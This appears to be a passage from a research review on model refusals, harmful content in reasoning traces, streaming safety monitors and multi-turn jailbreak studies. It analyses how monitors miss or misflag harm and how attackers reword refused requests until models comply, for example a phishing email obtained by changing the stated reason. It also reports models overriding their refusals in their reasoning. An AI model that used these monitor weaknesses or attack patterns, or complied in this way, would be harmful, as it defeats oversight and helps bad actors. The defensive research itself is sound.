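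Another 29 responses opened by agreeing and never explicitly declined, but a panel of judge models rated them as refusals. Even counting these, only 0.7% of the refusals opened with agreement. Refusals without a stock opening more often deflected the request, objected to it or declined in unusual words.

These figures probably miss late refusals, because Howard and colleagues stopped every response at 128 tokens. If a model followed a harmful request for 200 tokens and then broke off, the judges would have seen only the compliant part. The study therefore shows that refusals rarely change direction in their first hundred or so tokens, but doesn't measure how often a model stops itself later.

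A refusal can also follow a neutral opening. Of the 10,190 randomly sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B at each of three temperatures, about 4% began with an acknowledgement such as "I understand" and declined within the first 220 characters. This figure is an undercount because the researchers counted only refusals that fitted none of their earlier categories. Stock openings became less common as sampling became more random, falling from 75.8% of refusals at a temperature of 1.0 to 51.1% at 2.0.

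Howard and colleagues also sampled ten new responses, at the highest temperature, to each of the 31 prompts that had produced agreement followed by a refusal. Of these 310 responses, 104 were coherent and did not refuse, and 31 were harmful. The share that did not refuse was similar for prompts that had produced other refusals the software missed, so there is no sign that opening with agreement made a refusal less likely to recur.

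### Harmful behaviour in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can contain harmful text before the answer begins. *When Safety Fails Before the Answer* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HarmThoughts, a dataset of 1,018 traces from four open-weight reasoning models. Each of its 56,931 sentences has one of 16 labels for what it contributes to the reasoning. The table groups these labels.

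| Role of the sentence | Behaviours included | Sentences | Share | Average per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way for harm | Overriding the impulse to refuse, recasting the request as acceptable, adding an empty disclaimer, assuming good intent, adopting a persona | 2,820 | 5.0% | 2.8 |
| Carrying out the harmful task | Planning it, supplying information, checking accuracy, working around obstacles, avoiding detection | 36,409 | 64.0% | 35.8 |
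| Preserving safety | Noting risks, suggesting safer alternatives, citing rules | 4,850 | 8.5% | 4.8 |
| Neutral | Assessing what the user wants, weighing ethics, filler | 12,852 | 22.6% | 12.6 |

In these traces, sentences that carry out the harmful task outnumber those that reason toward complying by about 13 to 1. The models noted risks in 2,919 sentences and overrode a tendency to refuse in 296.

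These shares describe harmful traces only. Kakkar and colleagues started with a collection of 4,358 traces, kept the 2,017 that its creators had rated harmful or partially harmful, and sampled 785 harmful and 233 partially harmful ones.

HarmThoughts labels 68.9% of trace sentences as harmful, compared with FineHarm's 46.0% for responses to harmful prompts. This difference does not show that harm is denser in reasoning, because HarmThoughts also counts planning and fact-checking as harmful when they serve a harmful task. Only 39.2% of trace sentences supply harmful information.

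### Early and late behaviours in a trace

Kakkar and colleagues describe harm as unfolding in stages, in which a model suppresses its refusal, justifies complying, divides the task into steps and then works them out. In their definitions, behaviours that disable safety "typically appear early", empty disclaimers should follow the decision to comply, and checks for accuracy can come at any point. However, the dataset's published counts show only how often each behaviour occurs, so they cannot confirm this order.

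One fully worked example departs from this pattern. In a 47-sentence trace about writing a telephone scam, the model starts planning the harmful task in sentence 3 and supplies harmful detail in sentence 4. It doesn't justify the task until sentences 32 and 33, about 70% of the way through, when it describes the script as educational and supposes that the user might be a writer or a trainer.

Other examples follow the expected order more closely. Kakkar and colleagues asked ordinary chat models to reason step by step and printed three of the traces. In one, the model gave a disclaimer, mentioned the law and the risks, and then provided harmful instructions. In another, it noted the danger, overrode its own caution, recommended professional help and then gave harmful guidance. The third trace started by assuming good intent but ended without harmful instructions. The researchers chose these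 examples to illustrate their categories, so they show that both orders occur but not which is more common.

The labelling rules also limit what HarmThoughts can show about where harm begins in a trace. Annotators had to label the first sentence as a neutral assessment of the user's intent unless the model was adopting a harmful identity. Apart from that exception, the labels cannot mark harm as beginning in the first sentence, whatever it contains.

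Some labels depend on what comes later. A sentence saying that an activity is illegal counts as preserving safety if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer, which is a harmful behaviour, if the model then complies. The onset of harm in a finished trace can therefore be a sentence that nobody could have identified as harmful when the model wrote it. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), another sentence-labelled dataset of traces, handles warnings more narrowly, with a separate label for sentences that mention a risk while giving harmful details, so the harm is in the sentence itself.

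Label quality varies with the level of detail. People labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check Claude's labels, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label occurred in the human and machine sets and found similar proportions. This does not show that Claude labelled individual sentences correctly, since two annotators can use a label equally often but for different sentences.

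When given examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as the dataset for about 70% of the sentences it classified. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states were much better at separating harmful sentences from all others than at telling the 16 behaviours apart. The broad shares in the table are therefore more reliable than the count for any one behaviour.

Sentence boundaries are another source of error. In another printed example, one numbered "sentence" contains more than twenty actual sentences, including the model's confusion about the prompt, an account of how authorities detect false documents and the start of advice on avoiding detection. Because all of this gets one label, it is impossible to recover from the label exactly where the harmful text begins.

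### Harm in the trace without harm in the answer

A reasoning trace and its answer can differ in whether they are harmful. A model might work out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse, which matters if users can read the trace. It might also reason cautiously and then comply with a harmful request. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that refusal drops abruptly late in the reasoning of poorly aligned models, which could lead to a harmful answer after a mostly cautious trace.

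Kakkar and colleagues argue that safe outputs can hide unsafe reasoning. They found seven requests for which one model complied fully (a safety rating of 1.0) and another complied partially (0.5). In two of the seven pairs, the partially compliant model had the larger share of harmful sentences in its reasoning trace. In one of these pairs, its share was 62.5%, compared with 41.7% for the fully compliant model.

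The ratings, however, seem to describe the traces rather than the answers. The dataset's total compliance score is 901.5, which is exactly the total when each of the 785 traces rated harmful counts as 1 and each of the 233 rated partially harmful counts as 0.5. If the ratings do describe the traces, the comparison shows that a trace's overall rating can disagree with a count of its harmful sentences. It provides no evidence about the answers, and even the "safer" traces were partially harmful.

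HarmThoughts also cannot show how often a harmful answer follows a harmless trace, because it contains no traces rated harmless. Measuring both kinds of mismatch requires a sample that includes harmless traces and rates each trace and answer separately. According to Kakkar and colleagues, an earlier dataset called SafeChain rates them separately. The Qwen team does so in one of its training methods, which rewards a model only if the team's guard model rates both the trace and the answer safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not break down its results by whether the trace or the answer was unsafe.

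Even with separate ratings, judges' errors can make a trace and its answer appear to differ in harmfulness when they don't. Kakkar and colleagues cite evidence that guard models perform considerably worse on traces than on answers, partly because traces mix safe and unsafe text and often mention harmful topics innocently. Suppose the trace and answer are both harmful in 30% of cases and both harmless in the rest, and that a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, but catches 80% of harmful traces and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If its errors on the two are independent, the judge will find harm only in the trace in about 16% of cases, and only in the answer in about 8%.

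## How early a monitor can recognise a harmful response

A company can check a response after the model has finished it or while the model is still writing. A guard that checks the finished text has all the evidence, but if the company shows the text as the model writes it, the user may read the harmful part before the guard reacts. If the company holds the text back until the check is finished, every user has to wait, including those with harmless requests. A streaming monitor avoids both problems by checking the text written so far, but it has less evidence.

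Precision and recall are standard measures for such monitors. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), often multiplied by 100.

A guard that works well on finished responses can work badly on unfinished ones. *From Judgment to Interference* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on complete responses. Its F1 score, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, was 92.8 on complete responses but 78.6 when it had to judge the growing text after every token. It still caught 98.4% of the harmful responses, but flagged 36.8% of the harmless ones. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes another streaming monitor, likewise argues that guards without access to later tokens often block sensitive but harmless text and become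 less reliable under jailbreak attacks.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

The researchers' solution, published in June 2025, was the Streaming Content Monitor, a Qwen2.5 model trained to judge unfinished text. After each token, it uses the prompt and the response so far to estimate the probability that the response is harmful. Its training combines three objectives:

1. The score for each token should match the token's label in FineHarm.
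2. A second scorer, which the researchers remove after training, should give the right verdict on the whole response.
3. The token scores should be consistent with that verdict.

For the third objective, let h be the second scorer's probability that the whole response is harmful, and m the highest score of any single token. The penalty is −log(1 − h + hm). If h = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. This penalty teaches the monitor that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token.

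The penalty does little to discourage false alarms in harmless responses. If h = 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the penalty is only 0.01, so the first objective has to discourage these false alarms. Consistent with this, leaving out the third objective lowered the 7-billion-parameter monitor's recall on harmful responses from 97.2% to 92.4% and raised its precision from 97.1% to 99.0%.

In use, the monitor stops the response once k tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have scored above a threshold. As the researchers increased k, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for filtering children's content, where a missed harmful response matters more than a false alarm, and a larger k for customer service.

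The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18% of their tokens. Its accuracy was close to that of guards that read complete responses, and its largest version had an average F1 score of 97.5.

These scores come from a held-out part of FineHarm, so the test responses resemble the training data. In Fang, Chen and colleagues' *NExT-Guard* (2026), the same monitor averaged an F1 score of 74.5 for the harmful class on three other collections of responses.

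### Early flags and evenly spread harm

The monitor can detect harm early even though harmful words are spread roughly evenly through FineHarm's responses, because it needs to see only a few of them. An average harmful response to a harmful prompt has about 416 words, 32.8% of them labelled harmful. If the harmful words are evenly spread, the first tenth of the response contains about 14. The researchers chose the monitor's limit, k, from values between 1 and 10, so the monitor could often reach it within that tenth. The late stops presumably include responses that open with safe text.

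The prompt gives the monitor further evidence. In FineHarm, a rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 37.5% of the harmless ones, without using the text of either. The 7-billion-parameter guard trained on complete responses had nearly the same error rates when it classified unfinished text. This could be a coincidence, since a smaller version flagged only 20.8% of the harmless responses. The largest Streaming Content Monitor flagged just 2.3% of them, so it must use the response as well. Even so, it may stop a response after less harmful text when the prompt is harmful.

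Fang and colleagues tested whether such early stops occur where the harm begins. They sampled 300 responses whose unsafe passages were easy to locate and had people mark the unsafe tokens. Both the Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard tended to flag responses before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to individual keywords.

Alternatively, the monitors may have correctly predicted harm that had not yet appeared. A test containing only unsafe responses cannot distinguish the two explanations, because every response the monitors flag turns out to be harmful. In either case, the 18% average is the point at which the monitors flagged a response, and the harm probably began later than that in some responses.

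Fang and colleagues propose NExT-Guard, a monitor that needs no labels for individual tokens. It starts with a guard trained on complete responses and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find features that were more active in unsafe samples than in safe ones, the researchers scored each feature by the difference between its average activity in the two groups, divided by the sum of its standard deviations in each, and typically kept the top 32. As the model writes a response, the monitor adds up the activity of these features, weighted by their scores, and stops the response when the total crosses a threshold.

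NExT-Guard's first flags matched the human-marked onsets more closely than those of the other two monitors. This timing result is more informative than its lead in average F1 score, which comes almost entirely from one of the three collections. NExT-Guard averaged 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best earlier streaming monitor. On SafeRLHF, it scored 88.8 and no other streaming monitor exceeded 63.7. It trailed the best earlier streaming monitor by 3.4 points on a second collection and led by 0.2 points on the third.

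### How soon a monitor reacts to harm

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To prevent isolated errors from stopping a response, it raises a flag only when two tokens in a row are labelled controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team tested its timing on responses in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In about 86% of the 813 plain responses, the first flag fell within the marked sentence.

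The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a different measure for the 569 samples that included a reasoning trace: the monitor detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because 128 tokens can span several sentences. The Qwen team attributes the greater difficulty of detecting unsafe content in reasoning traces to their informal, unstructured writing.

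The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which reads only part of the text, scored about two F1 points lower on average than the full-text version. On English responses, the gap ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 points across the three model sizes. On a separate test of reasoning traces, the middle-sized streaming version scored 85.4, slightly above the full-text version's 84.0. This suggests that the problem with traces is more late detection than missed harm.

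A monitor can always react sooner by flagging more responses, but the 86% figure comes without a matching false-alarm rate. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compares three monitors on the same 813 responses, with each monitor's threshold set to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of 1,703 safe responses. The monitors are the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard; SingProbe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal states; and the paper's own monitor, ToRA, which reuses most of the main model's computation. The delay in the table is the median number of tokens between the onset and the first flag.

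| Monitor | Caught at 5% false alarms | Delay at 5% | Caught at 1% false alarms | Delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |

Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% made every monitor miss many more harmful responses and react more slowly to those it caught. The limits also did not hold on other text. With thresholds set for 5% and 1% false alarms, Qwen3Guard flagged 8.6% and 1.9% of safe responses from another collection.

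Zibakhsh and colleagues also show that a monitor can judge whole responses well without detecting harm early. When they trained ToRA only on the last token of each response, it caught 19.9% of the harmful responses while they were still being written, at the 5% limit. Adding 128 labelled positions per response raised this to 83.5%. ToRA's F1 score on finished responses stayed near 81.5 throughout.

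Qwen3Guard supplied the labels for the added positions in unsafe training responses. It located an onset in 88.4% of these responses, and the researchers labelled the added positions in the rest as safe. The onset labels mainly made the monitor faster. In a pilot run without them, ToRA still caught 85.0% of the harmful responses, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5.

### False alarms from repeated checks

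A monitor that checks every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in a single response, while a guard that checks only the finished response has one. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% at each token, independent of the other tokens. A harmless response of 500 tokens then has a 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm. For 5,000 tokens, which a long reasoning trace can reach, the chance is about 39%. Keeping it to 1% for 500 tokens would require a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 50,000 tokens.

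Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the monitor reads almost the same text at neighbouring tokens. If the false alarms in the example came in runs of five, there would be a fifth as many separate runs, and about 1% of the 500-token responses would contain one. The rate of false alarms per response therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

Clustering also weakens rules that require several flagged tokens. With independent errors, requiring two flags in a row would cut the 4.9% to about 0.0005%. If errors came in runs of five, the same rule would prevent none of them. The Streaming Content Monitor never resets its count of flagged tokens, so a long harmless response has more chances to reach k than a short one.

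A monitor can also check less often. *SentGuard* (2026) criticises token-level guards for unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, and proposes checking each completed sentence instead. If the 500 tokens form 25 sentences, a monitor that is wrong on 0.2% of its checks would flag only 4.9% of harmless responses. Waiting for complete sentences delays detection by up to one sentence. SentGuard keeps unchecked text in a buffer and shows the user only sentences that have passed, so the delay slows the display without exposing the user to more harmful text.

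### The cost of reading along

Companies could also run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the growing text, but it would have to read the beginning many times. Suppose a guard checks a 1,024-token response every 32 tokens and keeps none of its earlier computation. It reads 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on up to 1,024. The 32 checks total 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 tokens, or 16.5 times as many as a single pass. For a response twice as long, the ratio would be 32.5.

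The Qwen team simulated this procedure with the full-text version of Qwen3Guard, using the same interval of 32 tokens. The guard's processing time grew much faster than the length of the response. The streaming version keeps its earlier computation and processes only each new token, so its processing time grew almost in proportion to the length.

A separate guard adds a lot of time even without re-reading, because a second model has to process every token. *AERIC* (2026) measured how much time monitors added to responses of up to 64 tokens from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The streaming Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters added 79.4%. Two ordinary guards that re-read the text every eight tokens added 158.7% and 216.7%. The AERIC monitor, which uses internal states that the main model has already computed, added 2.3%.

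Other monitors built into the main model add similarly little running time. In a test with about 2,000 tokens of context, ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, compared with 1.6% for SingProbe and 85.9% for a Qwen3Guard the same size as the main model. *PGuard* (2026), a monitor from Alibaba, added 0.8% to 2.3% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model. It can also issue a score every few tokens instead of at every token. The versions that keep a running summary of the text still update it at every token, so the tokens between scores count towards the next score.

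In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train the main model to monitor itself by writing a special token whenever it is producing harmful content or is about to.

### Whether the first token is enough

If the outcome of a response is often settled near its start, a monitor might be able to predict harm after only the first token. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote full responses to prompts from five safety datasets, and three judge models rated the responses. The researchers kept only those on which all three judges agreed, then tried to predict the verdict from the model's internal state just after it had written the first token.

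This state consists of many thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to safety. ForeSight reduces it in four steps:

1. For each layer of the model, it fits a simple classifier with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero.
2. It keeps the numbers whose weights differ most between the harmful and harmless classes.
3. It groups numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples and averages each group.
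4. It gives more weight to layers that predicted well on validation data, and a small neural network makes the final prediction.

In one test on the Llama model, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648.

ForeSight's F1 scores ranged from 63.7 to 79.3 on Llama and from 72.0 to 83.1 on Qwen. Full-text Qwen3Guard, which received the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response, scored between 45.5 and 69.1. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard, which was trained to judge the text it receives. If the first ten tokens are harmless, "safe" is the correct label for them even when the rest of the response is harmful.

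Wang and colleagues trained a text classifier to predict the final verdict from the first ten tokens, which provides a fairer comparison. It scored between 37.7 and 55.9 on both models. The internal state therefore carries information about the outcome that the opening words do not show. This fits the earlier finding that the first word of a reasoning trace is a poor predictor.

The highest F1 score, ForeSight's 83.1 for Qwen on one dataset, rests on very little evidence. ForeSight and the text classifier both had an accuracy of 98.9%, but the text classifier's F1 score was 49.7. These numbers are exactly what would result if only one of 94 test responses were harmful, and ForeSight caught it but raised one false alarm, while the text classifier called everything safe. The Llama results are more reliable because that model produced a better mix of harmful and harmless responses.

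ForeSight also did less well on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 score fell to between 41.9 and 59.3 for Llama and between 58.7 and 72.2 for Qwen. These scores seem to be averages over the harmful and harmless classes. On such a measure, giving every response the same label can score up to 50, so some of the Llama results are no better than that method could achieve. A first-token forecast could justify watching a response more closely, but it is too unreliable to be the only reason for stopping one. Later text makes harm easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that internal signs of harm became clearer at the markers they inserted into longer responses.

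AERIC makes a forecast at every token, with the aim of firing shortly before harm begins. It combines three scores:

- The first estimates whether the onset will come within a set number of tokens, using FineHarm's labels.
- The second recognises safe and supportive text and lowers the alarm.
- The third measures whether the response is moving in an unsafe direction compared with safe responses to the same prompt.

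The monitor smooths the combined score by giving the newest value a weight of 30% and the previous average a weight of 70%.

On personal advice, AERIC ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a streaming Qwen3Guard. On a set of conversations whose harm depends on context, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%. Most of AERIC's success on advice came from recognising safe text. It ranked the advice pairs correctly 68.7% of the time with only the first score, and 84.3% when the second was added.

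To test how early AERIC fires, the researchers gave two models harmful requests and set AERIC's threshold so that the monitor fired on at most 10% of safe examples in separate data. On one set of requests, AERIC fired within eight tokens for 57.5% of the Qwen model's responses and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. Qwen3Guard fired within 64 tokens for only 10.6%. Across both models and two sets of requests, 74% to 93% of AERIC's alarms came in the first eight tokens.

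These figures do not show that AERIC predicted harm, because nobody labelled the responses as harmful or harmless. If the model refused many of the requests, as safety-trained models are meant to, Qwen3Guard may have been right not to flag its responses, and AERIC may have been reacting to the prompts. The monitors' settings also differed, because the researchers tuned AERIC's threshold to fire as often as the 10% limit allowed but left Qwen3Guard at its standard setting.

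Some defects are hard to recognise early, even for human readers. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, ran a pilot study with outputs that automatic checks had rated unsafe. Three people read the first quarter of each output and judged whether it was unsafe. They identified 88% of the bad answers to questions and 71% of the toxic texts, but only 8% of the bad code samples. After reading three quarters of each code sample, they identified 15% of the bad ones.

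The study used only 50 randomly chosen outputs and defined "unsafe" broadly. The bad answers were untruthful, and the bad code had failed its tests. The 8% therefore measures how early people can spot a bug, and the share for malicious code could be quite different. Since every output was unsafe, the study could not measure false alarms. The difference between the tasks is still plausible, because a false claim is complete as soon as the model has written it, whereas whether a program works may depend on lines the model has not yet written. Harmful instructions whose danger depends on how the steps fit together would pose the same problem for a streaming monitor.

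## At which turn attacks first succeed

An attacker can reword a refused request and try again, or start with harmless questions and work towards a harmful one. Several studies have recorded the turn in which such attacks first produce a harmful response. Most successes came early, often in the first turn. A count of first successes can be heavily weighted towards early turns even when those turns are no riskier than later ones, so these results don't settle whether most harm occurs early.

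### Why first successes cluster early

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success at every turn, and the attacker stops after succeeding. Of 100 such attacks, an average of 50 succeed in the first turn, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third and 6.25 in the fourth, because fewer attacks continue to each later turn. If p is the chance of success at each turn, the share that first succeed at turn t is p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, which is always largest at the first turn.

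A better measure is turn risk, the chance that the response at a given turn is harmful among conversations that reach that turn. When attacks stop at the first success, it equals the number of first successes at a turn divided by the number of conversations that got that far. In this invented example, turn risk rises while the number of first successes falls:

| Turn | Conversations reaching it | First successes | Turn risk |
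|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

Turn risk can also mislead if some requests are easier than others. Suppose 50 requests have a 60% chance of success at every turn and another 50 have a 5% chance. The easier requests tend to succeed and drop out sooner, so turn risk for the whole group falls from 32.5% in the first turn to 21.3% in the second and 13.3% in the third, although the chance for each request never changes.

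### Ten rounds against three models

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) followed 15 conversations with three models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model had one conversation for each of five harmful tasks, which included writing a phishing email, a script for overloading a website and a fake academic abstract. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the attacks, reading the target's response before each new message. Owiredu-Ashley had fine-tuned it for the purpose because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests.

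The three target models also served as judges. After each round, all three scored the latest response from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, a complete and directly usable answer. If at least two judges gave a score of 4 or more, the attack succeeded and the conversation ended. Otherwise it continued for up to ten rounds, unless the attacker refused twice in a row.

Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. All three judges gave those three responses the maximum score.

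| Round | Conversations reaching it | First successes | Turn risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |
| 3 to 10 | 11 in each round | 0 | 0% |

The success in round two is the only clear case of an attacker adapting to a refusal. GPT-5.2 had flatly refused to write the phishing email. The attacker then gave a different reason for wanting it, and the model wrote a detailed email.

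Successful attacks dropping out is not the only reason successes cluster early in these conversations. Excluding three rounds in which the attacker refused to write anything, the models faced 112 attacks, four of which succeeded, a rate of 3.6%. If that rate had applied in every round, the probability of three or more successes in the first round would have been about 1.5%. Differences between the tasks could still explain the pattern. The fake abstract accounted for two of the three first-round successes, and two of the five tasks never succeeded against any model.

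Five conversations per model are too few to reveal much about any one model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two conversations and the other models in one each, and one more successful attack would raise a model's rate by 20 percentage points. Each model also faced each task only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the same attack ran again. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, and warns against treating any finding as a stable property of a model.

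In the conversations where the attack failed, the scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have detected a persistent attacker and refused more firmly. The attacker may also have become less effective. Its training examples were all single messages, and in trial runs of up to 30 turns it tended to abandon its task after about 15 and thank the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley therefore limited the conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker to stay on task, but a more capable attacker might still have done better in the later rounds.

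The judges might also have missed some harm in later rounds. They saw only the latest response, so they could not recognise harmful instructions that a model had given in harmless-looking pieces over several rounds.

### New attempts are not further turns

A much larger study seems to show the same early clustering, but it counts refinement steps rather than conversation turns. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. In one family of attacks, an attacker model reworded each request in up to three refinement steps, guided by the target's earlier responses. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 (52%) and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1 (54%).

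Each refinement step starts a new conversation with the target. The attacker has a record of the earlier refusals, but the target receives only the new version of the request. A success at the third step is therefore a harmful response to the first message of a conversation. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time would process only a single turn, and would need to link several conversations to detect the earlier attempts.

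Repeated attempts added successes, but later attempts were less productive than the first. Against Fable 5, about 3.2% of the requests succeeded at the first step and about 1.5% of the remaining ones at each of the next two, perhaps because the requests that remained were harder. More than 90% of the requests never succeeded, so hardly any dropped out between steps. If every step had had the same chance of success, the first would therefore have produced only about 34% of the successes, a smaller share than it actually did.

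These shares are approximate because the totals do not match the paper's main results, which list 393 confirmed successes against Fable 5 for this family of attacks and 685 against Fable 5.1. Franco does not explain the difference. An earlier version of the study used three judge models instead of five, which may account for part of it.

How much further attempts helped also varied by model. In another family of attacks, the attacker reworded each request once, without seeing the target's response. This worked for 7.6% of the requests against Fable 5.1, close to the 8.8% for the three-step search. Against Fable 5, the single rewording worked for 0.4%, compared with 5.0% for the search. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference between the targets.

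In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted turns within a conversation and found that the median successful attack took one turn on all four models they tested. However, they had trained their attacker with larger rewards for earlier successes.

### Results that favour later turns

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MultiBreak* that the more turns an attack had, the more it outperformed a single message with the same harmful goal. They built 10,389 scripted attacks for the comparison, each with two to six user messages written in advance. In the five categories of harm where single messages worked least often, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

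This comparison favours the longer attacks in three ways. A different model wrote the single messages, so the two kinds of attack differ in quality as well as length. Song and colleagues also kept a script only if it had succeeded in at least 75% of tests against a group of other models, and they describe no such selection for the single messages. The 44.8-point figure comes from categories they chose because single messages had done badly there. Some of those low rates were probably partly due to chance, and if so, almost any second measurement would look like an improvement.

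A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Song and colleagues had their trained attackers convert 50 new harmful requests into conversations of two to six turns and of seven to ten turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Target model | Original request, one turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
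| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations of two to six turns succeeded more often than the original one-turn requests on all three models, but going beyond six turns made little difference on two models and lowered the success rate on the third. Even the first improvement may not be due to length, because a trained attacker wrote the conversations, while the one-turn requests were plain. A carefully written single message might have worked just as well. The sample was also small. With 50 requests, a one-turn success rate of 8.0% is only four successes.

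Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, measured length differently. Their study, which appeared in the journal *EPJ Data Science* in November 2025, defines conversational length as the total length of everything the user writes:

CL = L(u₁) + L(u₂) + … + L(uₙ)

Here L(uᵢ) is the length of the user's i-th message in characters, tokens or bits. In one of the paper's examples, two short questions about Paris total 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character. One long message can therefore have a greater conversational length than ten short ones.

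Burden and colleagues applied the measure to about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful responses from Anthropic's early models. They compared the fifth of conversations rated most harmful with the fifth rated least harmful. The most harmful fifth had a slightly higher median length and included more very long conversations, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

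Conversation length also predicted harm much better for some models than for others. Burden and colleagues trained a classifier on length and a related measure of how predictable the user's messages were. For a model without safety training, the classifier ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 81.8% of the time. For a model trained with human feedback to avoid harm, the figure was 62.2%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

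The study does not identify the turn in which the harm occurred, so a long conversation rated as harmful could have turned harmful in its first response. Harmful answers could also make conversations longer, because a person who gets one may ask for more details, while a person who gets a refusal may give up. Burden and colleagues also describe a case in which harm emerged late, although one case cannot show how often this happens. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing statements only after a journalist had asked it a series of probing questions.

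### Turn limits, stopping rules and scoring

A study's design can affect how early attacks appear to succeed. A turn limit makes success look earlier, because attacks that would have succeeded after the limit count as failures. If the chance of success is 10% at every turn and there is no limit, attacks succeed on turn 10 on average. With a limit of ten turns, the average among successful attacks is 4.6, and with a limit of three it is 1.9. Averages from studies with different limits are therefore not comparable.

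Stopping a conversation at the first success shows when it first turned harmful, but not whether later responses would also have been harmful. In *ADVERSA*, the three conversations that succeeded in round one provide no information about rounds two to ten. This matters for monitoring because a real attacker who gets a harmful answer may well continue.

Some studies let the conversation continue and judge only its last response, so they miss any attack that succeeded earlier but ended with a refusal or a harmless answer. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of automated attackers both by whether the last response was harmful and by whether any of the first ten was. The table gives averages over five target models for 159 harmful requests, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

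| When the attacker stopped | Average turns | Harmful last response | Any harmful response | Successes missed by judging only the last response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always after ten turns | 10.0 | 17.6% | 63.0% | 72% |
| Always after seven turns | 7.0 | 67.4% | 83.8% | 20% |
| When the attacker decided that it had succeeded | 3.7 | 82.2% | 88.8% | 7% |
| When a separate judge model reported success | 4.6 | 67.9% | 72.1% | 6% |

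The attackers that could not stop early lost the most successes because their conversations often continued past the harmful response. The loss also depended on the target, ranging from 11% on a small Qwen model to 36% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the seven-turn attacker.

Judging only the last response also distorts the timing of successes. If every attack has six turns and only the sixth response counts, all the successes will appear to come at turn six, including those that first happened at turn two.

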